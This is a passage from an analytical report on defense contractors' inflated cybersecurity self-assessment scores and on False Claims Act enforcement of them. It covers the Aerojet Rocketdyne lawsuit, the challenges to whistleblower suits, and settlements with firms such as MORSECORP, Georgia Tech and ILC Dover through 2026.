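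It is hard to judge what share the 156 represent without knowing how many scores were on file. Still, the prospect of an inspection led these firms to withdraw most of what they had claimed. The most extreme correction, to −203, may itself have been careless, since an accurate −203 would mean that the company neither restricted who could log on to its computers nor controlled who could enter the building.

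DIBCAC staff also listed the ten requirements that contractors most often failed (Henderson and Spence 2022, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*). FIPS-validated encryption came first and multifactor authentication second, followed by fixing software flaws, assessing risk and scanning for vulnerabilities. Three of the ten concerned activity logs, and the last two were testing incident response and keeping a standard configuration for company computers. The Inspector General's auditors had found several of the same weaknesses.

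Meeting those ten requirements would not have been enough for firms averaging −58, which must have had trouble with much of the standard. A firm that failed only those ten would lose at most 36 points and score at least 74. In DelRosso's figures, the ten accounted for only 29 percent of all failures, and the rest were spread over the other 100 requirements.

These checks did not become routine for most contractors. In October 2024 the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) still described a system that relied on bidders' own statements, which DIBCAC verified "in some instances".

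### Higher scores and less confidence in 2025 and 2026

Later industry-wide figures come mainly from companies that sell compliance services. One of them, CyberSheath, commissions an annual survey from the polling firm Merrill Research. MeriTalk (2026) gives the results published in August 2026, which cover 302 contractors, alongside those of earlier years.

| Year | Average reported score | Very or extremely confident that their score was accurate |
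|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | not given |
| 2023 | −15 | not given |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

The average score rose by 63 points in two years, while the share of firms confident in their scores fell by almost a third. Contractors may have been claiming more than they had achieved, or they may have learned enough about the standard to doubt their earlier answers. The second explanation fits a little better, because the share that found the requirements very hard to understand fell from 54 to 40 percent over the same two years. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of firms each year.

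In 2022, Merrill's respondents reported an average score of −25, while the 16 firms in DelRosso's comparison had given themselves 56. The gap may reflect differences between the groups or the small sample, but contractors may also have been more candid with a pollster than with their customer.

In the 2026 survey, respondents rated themselves 70 percent ready for certification on average, and 1 percent called themselves completely ready. Among those that had already had an outside assessment, 63 percent passed on the first attempt. Since 97 percent of this group had paid for help preparing, a failure rate of more than one in three suggests that even firms that paid for help misjudged their own compliance.

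CyberSheath benefits if contractors feel unprepared, so its survey should be read cautiously. The same applies to a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, considered the Kiteworks results consistent with CyberSheath's. But neither company had much to gain from reporting higher scores, so the rise in the average is somewhat more credible as an account of what firms were claiming.

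By the time these surveys appeared, the Pentagon had suspended its plan for outside certification and was again relying mainly on contractors' own figures. The North Carolina Military Business Center's *CMMC Phase II White Paper* (2026) explains that self-assessments, posted scores and annual affirmations all remained in force.

### Error, ambiguity and falsehood

Many contractors did not know the standard well enough to grade themselves. In a 2018 industry survey cited in the interim rule, 45 percent of respondents admitted they had not read NIST SP 800-171. DelRosso reported a common belief that multifactor authentication was required only for connections to outside systems, when the requirement covered any access over a network. A firm that made this mistake in good faith could overstate its score by up to 5 points.

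Weak security plans made such errors harder to notice. Amira Armond, who owned an assessment company, told contractors in September 2022 that too many plans just repeated the requirements, with statements such as "We have strong passwords". Her own plan, for a company of five people, was more than 100 pages long. A basic assessment is a review of the security plan, so a contractor whose plan restates each requirement as fact will find nothing missing.

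In other cases, two honest companies with similar networks could post different scores because of the scoring method itself. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency" counted as implemented if the firm had a plan to fix the deficiency, with no limit on how long it could last. A firm that had installed multifactor authentication for three-quarters of its users lost points if the rollout was unfinished, but could lose none if it had completed the rollout except on equipment that turned out to be incompatible. Specialized machinery that could never meet a requirement also counted as compliant if the firm described the exception in its security plan.

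Ambiguity of this kind probably explains differences of a few points, or perhaps a few dozen. It is a poor explanation for differences of more than 100 points, because a firm would have to misjudge at least 20 requirements to be that far off. Those scores suggest that the companies either had not seriously examined their systems or knowingly reported the wrong score.

The database doesn't show whether a contractor with a wrong score lied. The 156 firms that cut their scores in 2022 were evidently able to find out that their old scores were wrong, but some may never have checked until an inspection seemed likely. To establish that a contractor lied, an investigator needs to know what its managers had been told and when, as in the case of MORSECORP, which posted a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026).

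## How the False Claims Act turned a false attestation into fraud

A false security score can amount to fraud under the False Claims Act, the federal law against obtaining government money by deceit, even if nobody at the company knew for certain that the score was wrong. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough. Courts worked out how the act applies to contractors' cybersecurity largely in one lawsuit, filed in 2015 by a former security director against Aerojet Rocketdyne, which made rocket engines for the Pentagon and NASA.

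### What counts as a false claim

A company is liable if it knowingly presents a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false record or statement that is material to one. An early ruling in the Aerojet case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum & Order re: Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2019), lists four elements: the company made a false statement or engaged in fraudulent conduct, it did so knowingly, the falsehood was material, and the falsehood caused the government to pay money or give up money it was due.

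The claim is usually an invoice. A contractor that misstates its security may still deliver exactly the engines its invoice lists, so the invoice looks true. Courts can nevertheless treat it as false on any of three theories:

- Under express certification, the contractor plainly states that it complies with a requirement it has breached.
- Under implied certification, the contractor makes specific statements about what it supplied and stays silent about breaching a material requirement, which turns those statements into misleading half-truths.
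- Under promissory fraud, the contractor won the contract through a false statement or a promise it meant to break. Every later invoice under that contract then counts as false, even if its contents are accurate.

A wrong score is fraudulent only if the contractor submitted it knowingly, which the statute defines as acting with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Courts have held that innocent mistakes, negligence and differences of interpretation do not qualify. The hypothetical machine shop posted a score of 92 when a government assessor would have given it 74. If the owner worked through the standard in good faith and misunderstood its requirements for activity logs, she made an innocent mistake. If a consultant had already told her that nobody reviewed the logs, she knew the score was wrong. If she chose 92 without examining the network, a jury could find that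 she acted recklessly.

Materiality is harder to establish. A falsehood is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or is capable of influencing it. In 2016 the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, which also set out the conditions for implied certification. A requirement is not material merely because the government makes it a condition of payment, and minor violations do not count. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing of the violation, the Court said, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. The test posed a problem for the Pentagon, which in 2017 told contractors that a plan to meet the security requirements could count as compliance.

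A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus civil penalties.

### How a private citizen sues for the government

The act lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf. The relator files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, which has 60 days, or longer if a court agrees, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If the government declines, the relator may go on alone, but the government can still step in later, even to end the suit. Judge Willett (2026) describes this procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. In November 2026, his court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the whistleblower's claims in that case, which concerned Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials.

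A relator whose case the government takes over normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). A relator who proceeds without the government receives 25 to 30 percent. Outsiders usually can't see the defendant's security records, so this reward goes to the people most likely to know what managers had read before they signed.

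### What Aerojet knew and what it told its customers

Brian Markus joined Aerojet in June 2014 as senior director for cybersecurity, compliance and controls. Aerojet's Pentagon contracts were subject to the 2013 version of the DFARS clause, with its table of selected controls. NASA had its own security clause, which allowed no alternative measures.

That year Aerojet had the firm Emagined Security audit its systems. The auditors found that it fully met five of 59 controls, partly met 35 and did not meet 19. But according to the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021), Aerojet wrote to the Air Force that it complied with "the majority of the clause's requirements" and indicated that it met all of them at least in part. The table of controls it sent to the Army and other agencies marked ten as "in place and compliant".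 That is far short of a majority of 59, and twice the number the auditors had found. Aerojet did not explain the difference in court.

A later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order re: Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2022), describes other warnings. One auditing firm broke into Aerojet's network within four hours and recommended immediate action. A September 2013 memo reported four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" had left the network of Rocketdyne, which merged with Aerojet. Aerojet replied that it had not controlled that network at the time, but the two companies later combined their systems. The court saw no evidence that anyone had acted on the memo's recommendations or told the contracting agencies about the incidents.

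But Aerojet had told the Pentagon and NASA several times, in letters, meetings and conference calls, that it did not fully meet the rules. One official testified that she understood this from its letter, and the government was working with the company on a waiver. The dispute was over how much of its noncompliance Aerojet had disclosed, and nobody had kept a record of what it said in the meetings and calls.

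Markus said he refused in July 2015 to sign documents saying that Aerojet now complied, called its ethics hotline and filed an internal report. Aerojet dismissed him on 14 September, and he sued on 29 October. According to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022), his complaint also alleged that Aerojet had reported state-sponsored hacking attempts without mentioning that the targeted systems did not meet the minimum requirements.

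### The 2019 ruling

The government took until June 2018 to decide not to join the case. Markus continued alone, and Aerojet asked the court to dismiss his fraud claims, arguing that he had not shown its noncompliance was material. At that stage, a judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether they make a plausible case.

On 8 May 2019 Judge William Shubb let the two main fraud claims proceed. He dismissed a conspiracy claim, because a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and sent the claims about Markus's firing to arbitration. The law firm DLA Piper's client alert *Court finds that failure to comply with cybersecurity obligations* (2019) calls the ruling the first by a district court to hold that breaking a contract's cybersecurity requirements could expose a company to False Claims Act liability.

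Aerojet had argued that its contracts were for missile defense and rocket engines, so cybersecurity was not central to them. Shubb answered that a contractor had to meet the security rules before handling certain technical data. Compliance could therefore affect how much of the work Aerojet was able to do.

Correspondence that Aerojet itself submitted to the court supported Markus. A Pentagon representative had told a contracting officer that the department could not waive the rules, even for an urgent contract. The officer could award the contract, but Aerojet could not store, process or transmit controlled technical information until it fully complied. The representative expected full compliance to be a "relatively simple matter", based on Aerojet's letter. If Markus was right that the letter left out much of the problem, it had misled the representative about how far the company was from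 compliance.

### A government that knows and keeps paying

Aerojet's main defense, which rested on *Escobar*, was that its customers did not treat compliance as a reason to withhold payment. It noted that they kept buying after it told them it did not comply. The Pentagon and NASA awarded it new contracts even after learning of Markus's allegations. Dozens of other contractors had also admitted falling short and still received contracts, and the Pentagon had amended the clause and issued guidance to ease the burden on industry.

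The argument has some force, because the Inspector General found in 2019 that contracting offices bought from companies without checking their security. Shubb focused on what the government actually knew. An agency that has been told a supplier has some gaps may not know that the supplier meets only five of 59 controls. Even if the Pentagon never expected full compliance, how far a company fell short could still affect whether the Pentagon signed a contract. Aerojet had not shown that the government paid any company it knew to be as far from compliance as Aerojet was.

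Shubb also gave little weight to the contracts the government awarded after Markus sued. Those contracts might have involved different circumstances, and the question was what mattered to the government when it signed and paid for the earlier ones. He refused to treat the government's decision not to join the case as a sign that the claims were weak, since the government had not joined *Escobar* either.

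The Justice Department took up the same points two years later. On 6 October 2021 it announced a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, aimed at those who knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresent their security practices, or violate duties to monitor and report incidents. Two weeks later, it filed its statement in the Aerojet case. It still did not join the suit, but it wanted the court to read the law in a way that would preserve such cases.

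The Justice Department argued that a relator's complaint contains only allegations. Hundreds of relators accuse contractors every year, and agencies cannot cancel a contract each time and sometimes have no substitute. The department cited a case about supplies for troops in a war zone, in which the court reasoned that the more essential a contract is, the less continued payment proves about whether a requirement mattered. This reasoning protects agencies that depend on a single supplier, but it also weakens contractors' main evidence under *Escobar* that a requirement did not matter.

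The department also disputed Aerojet's evidence. The company had quoted a former Pentagon employee as saying that it was "not possible" to implement the 2013 clause. According to the department, he had been talking about applying all 263 controls in the NIST catalogue, and that was why the Pentagon had selected only 61. (The filings in the case give the number of controls variously as 59, 60 and 61.)

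On 1 February 2022 Shubb ruled that a jury would have to decide whether compliance was significant to the government. Compliance was an express term of the contracts, and jurors could infer that it was significant because the government could not protect its information without knowing where its contractors fell short. He also left falsity, knowledge and causation to the jury. To prove causation, Markus would have to show that the government would not have signed the contracts, or not on the same terms, had it known the truth. ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Notches Key Win for Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* describes the decision as the first major ruling to test the initiative, which began six years after Markus sued.

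The ruling also narrowed the case. Markus had listed 18 contracts. Shubb excluded six awarded after the suit began and five for which Markus had no evidence that the security clauses applied. He dismissed the false certification claim because Markus's only example was an invoice under a contract awarded after he sued. The promissory fraud claim remained for seven contracts.

Under this reasoning, a contractor's best protection is full disclosure. If Aerojet had sent its customers the full audit results and still won the contracts, it could have cited the awards as strong evidence that the gaps did not matter. The act makes it risky to hide weak security from the government, but a company that fully discloses its weaknesses can leave them unfixed for as long as the government is willing to buy.

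The mandatory scores introduced in 2020 help both sides in such a dispute. The company's claim is now a single number on file, so a relator no longer has to piece together a misrepresentation from letters and meetings. But because there is no minimum score, a company that posted 104 when its true score was 60 can argue that the Pentagon would have accepted 60. The relator would then need evidence that the difference mattered to the buying office.

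### Nineteen billion dollars or nothing

The two sides were even further apart on damages. Markus asked for $19,044,039,117, three times the sum of every invoice the government had paid under the contracts. This calculation treats the engines and research as worthless. Aerojet said the government had suffered no loss because it received everything it had ordered.

The Justice Department rejected Aerojet's position. It argued that the government had paid both for rocket engines and for having its data stored on a system that met certain security requirements, so it did not get full value if the system fell short, even if no one stole any data. The department compared the case to others in which a supplier delivered a usable product but broke a condition of the sale. In one, a meat company supplied the beef it had promised but allegedly broke a clause on the humane treatment of cattle. In another,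 a company sold the Army brake shoes without doing the required testing, and an appeals court upheld damages.

These cases support the principle but do not give a figure. A buyer can price untested brake shoes by estimating what it would have paid for them without the tests. Pentagon contracts did not list a separate price for protecting data, so it is harder to say how much less an engine is worth if its drawings were stored on an insecure network. Shubb found that the evidence supported neither $19 billion nor zero and left the amount to the jury.

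Markus and Aerojet settled on the second day of trial, 27 April 2022, before the jury reached a verdict, and the government announced the agreement on 8 July, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Cyber Whistleblowers* (2022). Aerojet paid $9 million, of which Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 percent, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*. The settlement was about 0.14 percent of the value of the invoices behind Markus's claim.

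No court found Aerojet liable. A federal trial judge in California ruled that claims like Markus's could go to a jury, but that ruling does not bind other courts. The case left open whether jurors would consider poor cybersecurity material and how much they would think it had cost the government. It also took more than six years, even with an unusually well-placed relator and an outside audit that contradicted the company's letters. The Justice Department later settled more cases, several over false security scores.

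### The constitutional challenge to relators

The Justice Department declined to take over Markus's case, so he pursued Aerojet for almost four years without the government as a party. Defendants in other cases argue that the Constitution forbids this. If they are right, the Justice Department would have to bring every such case itself.

The challenge gained ground in a health care case. Clarissa Zafirov, a physician, accused her employer and several insurers of exaggerating how sick their patients were to get higher Medicare payments. On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, dismissed the suit under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint officers of the United States. Mizelle reasoned that relators hold an office because they wield the government's power to enforce the law, and that Zafirov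 had "appointed herself" to it.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on 1 September 2026. An officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position established by law. The court found that relators don't hold such a position, and it did not decide whether they exercise significant authority. According to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court reasoned that a relator's role lasts for one case, nobody else can inherit it if the relator drops out, and the only pay is a one-time share of any recovery. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the Appointments Clause challenge, according to the National Law Review's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Holds False Claims Act Qui Tam Provision*.

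The defendants have two further arguments, which the Eleventh Circuit sent back to the trial court. They argue that the Constitution vests executive power in the president and charges him with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, so Congress cannot give part of that job to a private citizen whom he does not control. On 12 November the court also sent back a second suit, over an alleged fraud on a program for disadvantaged small businesses, as Minsky (2026) reported in *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*.

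The government's power to intervene and dismiss a suit, which the Fifth Circuit upheld the next day, partly answers the complaint about control, but it may not satisfy the Supreme Court. In a 2023 dissent quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that relator suits are in "something of a constitutional twilight zone", and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case. Four justices must agree to accept an appeal. Challenges are also pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Third Circuit case involves a judgment of more than $1.6 billion, but that court has referred it to mediation and may never rule on the issue.

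The uncertainty has not discouraged relators. The National Law Review reports that they filed a record 980 suits in fiscal year 2024, nearly 1,300 in fiscal year 2025, and more than 780 by about the middle of fiscal year 2026. These figures cover all fraud against the government, not just false claims about cybersecurity.

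## What the fraud cases showed, 2022 to 2026

After Aerojet paid $9 million in 2022, the Justice Department settled at least nine more cases over defense contractors' cybersecurity by November 2026, for a total of about $37 million. Most began, like Aerojet's, with a lawsuit by someone who had worked on the company's security or computer systems. None of the settlements included a finding that the company was liable, so most of what the public knows about these contractors is what the government alleged. The exception is MORSECORP, which admitted a list of facts.

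| Contractor and date | What it had told or promised the Pentagon | What the government alleged | How the case began | Payment | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, October 2024 | Scores that showed gaps, with dates for closing them | Wrong dates, repairs not pursued, unapproved cloud provider | Suit by a research laboratory's former chief information officer | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
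| MORSECORP, March 2025 | A score of 104 | A true score of −142, left uncorrected for 11 months | Suit by its head of security | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | To meet the security terms of 29 contracts and subcontracts | No security plan for a network holding defense data | Suit by a former director of engineering | $8.4 million | $1,512,000 |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant, July 2025 | To meet the security terms of an Air Force contract | Missing controls, data shared with a firm in Egypt | The companies' own disclosure | $1.75 million | None |
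| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | A campus-wide score of 98 | A score for no real system, a lab without antivirus software | Suit by two former members of its cybersecurity team | $875,000 | $201,250 |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | To meet the security terms of a Pentagon contract | Noncompliance from April 2020 to December 2023 | Suit by a former IT employee | $2.04 million | $375,823 |
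| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | To meet the security terms of their contracts and report valid scores | Dozens of missing controls, no valid scores | Suit by a former director of cybersecurity | $13 million | $2.35 million |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | To meet the security terms of 25 contracts and subcontracts | Inadequate security plans, poor control of access to data | Suits by two whistleblowers | $5 million | Not published |

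The Department of Justice also obtained $421,234 from Swiss Automation, a small machining company in Illinois that allegedly left drawings of parts unprotected.

The government relied on a false entry in the Pentagon's score database in only three of these cases. Most of the other contractors had simply signed contracts that required security and then sent invoices. The Justice Department treated even that signature as an attestation that could support a fraud claim.

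Penn State's scores showed that it had not met some requirements. But the government alleged that Penn State misstated when it would meet them and did not follow its plans for doing so, according to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M to Resolve False Claims*. The allegations covered 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Pentagon or NASA. Penn State said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

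### MORSECORP's uncorrected score

MORSECORP, a software developer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021, soon after the Pentagon made scores compulsory, it reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not change its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its security. The company admitted these facts as part of its settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*.

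The two scores are 246 points apart. Under the Pentagon's weights, a contractor that scores −142 has failed more than half of the 110 requirements. MORSE acknowledged that it had not fully implemented some controls whose absence could let an intruder exploit the network or remove defense data.

MORSE admitted two other failures. It did not have a consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it posted its score. From January 2018 to September 2022, it also used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host's security matched the baseline that the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets for cloud services.

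Kevin Berich, MORSE's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). By then the consultant's figure was six months old and the database still showed 104.

MORSE's admissions do not settle whether anyone there knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The company's knowledge after July 2022 is much clearer, because by then it had the consultant's lower figure and could no longer call the posted score an honest mistake. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

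### Georgia Tech's campus-wide score

In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its contracting arm, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that there was no campus-wide computer system to score. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud* describes it as a score for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that did not apply to any system that would handle the Pentagon's data.

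The case centered on the Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defense research. According to the government, the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and did not install, update or run antivirus tools on its computers and networks until December 2021. If so, the lab was still not running these tools when the university reported a score of 98.

A university could reasonably design a model network for its laboratories to copy and calculate the design's score. But a buyer would assume that a posted score described computers in use, and an official could not tell from the number 98 whether it did. A contractor could therefore apply the scoring method correctly and still mislead its customer by scoring the wrong system.

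Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, sued in July 2022. They alleged that the university had failed to implement the standard properly and had "hundreds of contracts" with the Pentagon. The government joined the case in February 2024 and focused its own complaint mainly on the one lab, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025).

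The research corporation paid $875,000 in September 2025, half of it as restitution. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, it "strictly denies" the allegations. Georgia Tech said in a statement reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" and that the university had worked hard to educate officials about its researchers' compliance.

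Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) calls the amount surprisingly small and compares it with Penn State's $1.25 million. The government may have come to doubt parts of its case, or the sum may only reflect the narrower focus on one lab. The parties did not explain the figure in their agreement.

Under the settlement, the government kept the right to bring criminal charges, pursue individuals, bar the corporation from contracts, and make claims about the computer systems of the separate Georgia Tech Research Institute. The corporation also agreed not to pass the payment or its legal costs on to the government through its contracts.

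### ILC's missing scores

ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Their $13 million settlement, announced on 3 November 2026, is the largest so far in a False Claims Act case about cybersecurity.

The government alleged that ILC knew about its weaknesses because its own consultants had told it in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of required controls. The consultants' findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21 if ILC had maintained the security plans needed to calculate a score, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The 2024 score would still have been 89 points short of full compliance.

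Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) gives the dates for the government's other allegations:

- ILC had no adequate security plan from January 2018 to March 2022, or from September 2022 to October 2024.
- It had no adequate plans of action from January 2018 to May 2019, or from January 2022 to September 2024.
- From November 2020 to October 2024, ILC Astrospace posted no score and ILC Dover had no accurate assessment supported by a security plan.
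- From February 2023 to October 2024, ILC stored sensitive data with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP baseline.

Crowell & Moring caution that the intervals between these periods are not findings that ILC complied.

The government alleged that ILC was ineligible for certain awards because it lacked the required assessments. If that is right, ILC's customers did not make even the simple check of whether it had a score. Much of the Pentagon work at issue was subcontracting, where prime contractors had to ask ILC for its score.

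ILC Dover's former director of cybersecurity brought the case. He alleged that ILC had "no organizational system" for identifying contracts that involved CUI, and that it took him until late 2023 to persuade managers to address the problem. He also claimed that ILC dismissed him for raising concerns. ILC appears to have resolved that claim for $180,000, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026).

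The whistleblower had also sued three other companies: ILC's former private equity owner, its later owner Ingersoll Rand, and Gray Analytics, a security company that had worked for ILC and was accredited to conduct CMMC assessments. The government took over only the claims against ILC, and he dropped the others. The case therefore did not establish whether an owner or a security adviser can also be liable for a contractor's false claims.

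ILC did not admit liability. Ingersoll Rand said it had resolved the issues before the settlement (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*).

### Failures that recurred

The government alleged missing or inadequate security plans at Raytheon, Georgia Tech, ILC and Johnson Controls, and MORSE admitted that it lacked a consolidated plan. At Raytheon, the network that allegedly had no written plan belonged to a cybersecurity division called Cyber Offense & Defense Experts, which used it from August 2015 to June 2021, according to The Record's *Defense contractors to pay $8.4 million over charges of failing to meet*. Raytheon did not admit fault. Nightwing, which joined the settlement, had since taken over one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, according to Alston & Bird.

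Security plans may come up so often in fraud cases partly because a missing plan is easy to prove. Engineers can disagree about whether a network meets a requirement, but a company without a plan cannot produce one for investigators. Missing documents may therefore be more common in these cases than their role in actual thefts would justify.

The Penn State, MORSE and ILC cases all involved cloud services. Employees share drawings and test results through email and online storage, so a company that buys an ordinary commercial service can unintentionally move CUI outside its protected network. The provider may not know that it holds defense data. ILC's whistleblower alleged that the company used the standard version of Microsoft's Office 365 for email instead of one made for government work.

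Stocktonia (2025) reported that Aero Turbine, a contractor in Stockton, California, lacked required controls from 2018 to 2020 and allegedly shared sensitive defense information with a software firm in Egypt that was not authorized to receive it. The company and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, disclosed the matter themselves. The Department of Justice gave them credit for cooperating but still described the payment as resolving their liability for "knowingly" failing to comply.

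Several contractors knew about their gaps long before they dealt with them. MORSE took 11 months to correct its score, Penn State allegedly let its repair plans lapse, and ILC still lacked dozens of controls six years after its first warning. In these cases a self-assessment, or an assessment the company had bought, found the problem, but the customer did not get accurate information in time.

Johnson Controls may have known less about its own systems. The company supplied heating, cooling and other building products and services to the Pentagon, NASA, and the Energy and Justice Departments. The government alleged that it failed to control access to protected information because it lacked "sufficient information regarding its systems, or sufficient control over its systems". A company in that position could not have attested accurately to its security, even if it had wanted to.

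### Payments without a known breach

The government obtained settlements without alleging that data had been stolen. Its allegations against ILC concerned missing controls, plans and assessments, and identified no cyberattack. Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* points out that the same is true of the allegations against Honeywell. Both companies settled on the basis that the government had paid for security it did not receive, the theory the Justice Department had put forward in the Aerojet case.

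Honeywell's whistleblower, Rachel Tenney, filed a complaint about a network used for quantum computing work, calling its firewall "a smokescreen to hide its inadequate security practices". She also alleged that the company had failed to report suspected incidents or breaches, according to the National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities*. The government's settlement covered only the failure to meet NIST SP 800-171, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). Honeywell admitted neither set of allegations.

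It is less clear whether settlements are smaller when there was no breach. Crowell & Moring (2024) noticed that Penn State's agreement did not mention restitution, unlike nearly all earlier ones under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative, and suggested that the lack of an incident might have made damages hard to prove. Two years later, ILC paid the largest sum on record with no breach alleged. The value of the contracts, the strength of the evidence and the length of the alleged failure may matter more, but the agreements do not show how the parties set the amounts.

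Where an agreement states restitution, the total settlement is about twice that amount. ILC paid $6.5 million in restitution out of $13 million, and Honeywell paid $972,628 out of $2,042,518. Companies that settled paid less than the triple damages and penalties they risked at trial. Arnold & Porter observes that very few have chosen to litigate. As a result, no jury has decided the questions about materiality and damages that the Aerojet case left open.

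### Counts and amounts

By early November 2026, Arnold & Porter had counted 17 settlements under the cyber-fraud initiative since 2021, ten of which concerned the DFARS clause and NIST SP 800-171. Johnson Controls settled a few days later, bringing the total to 18. Some of the 18 cases were outside defense. Illumina, for example, settled for $9.8 million in July 2025 over allegations that it sold the government gene-sequencing systems with vulnerable software.

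Settlements became more frequent in 2025. The Illumina and Aero Turbine settlements, both announced on 31 July, were the Justice Department Fraud Section's fifth and sixth cyber fraud settlements of that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors*. Georgia Tech's settlement followed in September.

For defense contractors, the known settlements add up as follows:

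| Year of announcement | Settlements | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (Aerojet) | $9.0 million |
| 2023 | None known | |
| 2024 | 1 | $1.25 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 | At least $15.6 million |
| 2026, to November | At least 3 | At least $20.0 million |

Including Swiss Automation's payment, the nine settlements after Aerojet's total $37.3 million, more than a third of it from ILC. Arnold & Porter counts ten settlements under the DFARS clause, which implies at least one more case. Some of the payments also cover work for NASA and other agencies, so the Pentagon recovered less than the total.

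Eight of the nine settlements came after the change of administration in January 2025. They are weak evidence of how eager the new administration was to bring such cases, because most of the lawsuits were filed before it took office. The whistleblowers in the Penn State, Georgia Tech and Honeywell cases sued in 2022, and the Honeywell case took about four years to settle. Later suits may still be under seal.

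### Why the cases do not give a rate

Nobody knows what share of false attestations ends in a settlement, so the roughly ten settlements don't show how many contractors made false attestations. If the share were one in 100, ten settlements would imply 1,000 such contractors, or about 2.6 percent of the 39,204 companies a year that the Pentagon counted under the DFARS clause. If it were one in 1,000, they would imply 10,000, or about a quarter.

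Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases that Arnold & Porter counted, and they typically had some responsibility for cybersecurity or information technology. A whistleblower has to understand the standard, see the evidence and be willing to sue an employer or former employer. A machine shop with 40 employees may have nobody who knows that its score is wrong. A qualified head of security makes a contractor safer but can also become a whistleblower, so the companies in these cases may have taken security more seriously than many that were never sued.

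The size of the whistleblower's reward also influences which cases appear. In the settlements after Aerojet's where the whistleblower's share is public, it was between 18 and 23 percent. Eighteen percent of a settlement the size of Swiss Automation's would be about $76,000, which is little reward for risking a career. Cases against larger contractors can pay whistleblowers more, so those contractors are probably overrepresented.

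Typical false attestations may also be closer to the truth than these cases suggest, since whistleblowers and government lawyers have reason to pursue the clearest ones. MORSE's error of 246 points was about twice the average gap in the government's small comparison of 16 contractors. But ILC's security does not look exceptional, because the −59 it would have scored in 2018 was close to the average that government assessors gave those 16.

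A reliable estimate would require inspecting contractors chosen without regard to suspicion. The Inspector General's audits of 2019 and 2022 came closest to this, finding weaknesses at all 19 contractors whose security they tested. But the auditors checked networks and did not try to establish what each company's managers knew when they signed.

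## Why contractors spent too little on security

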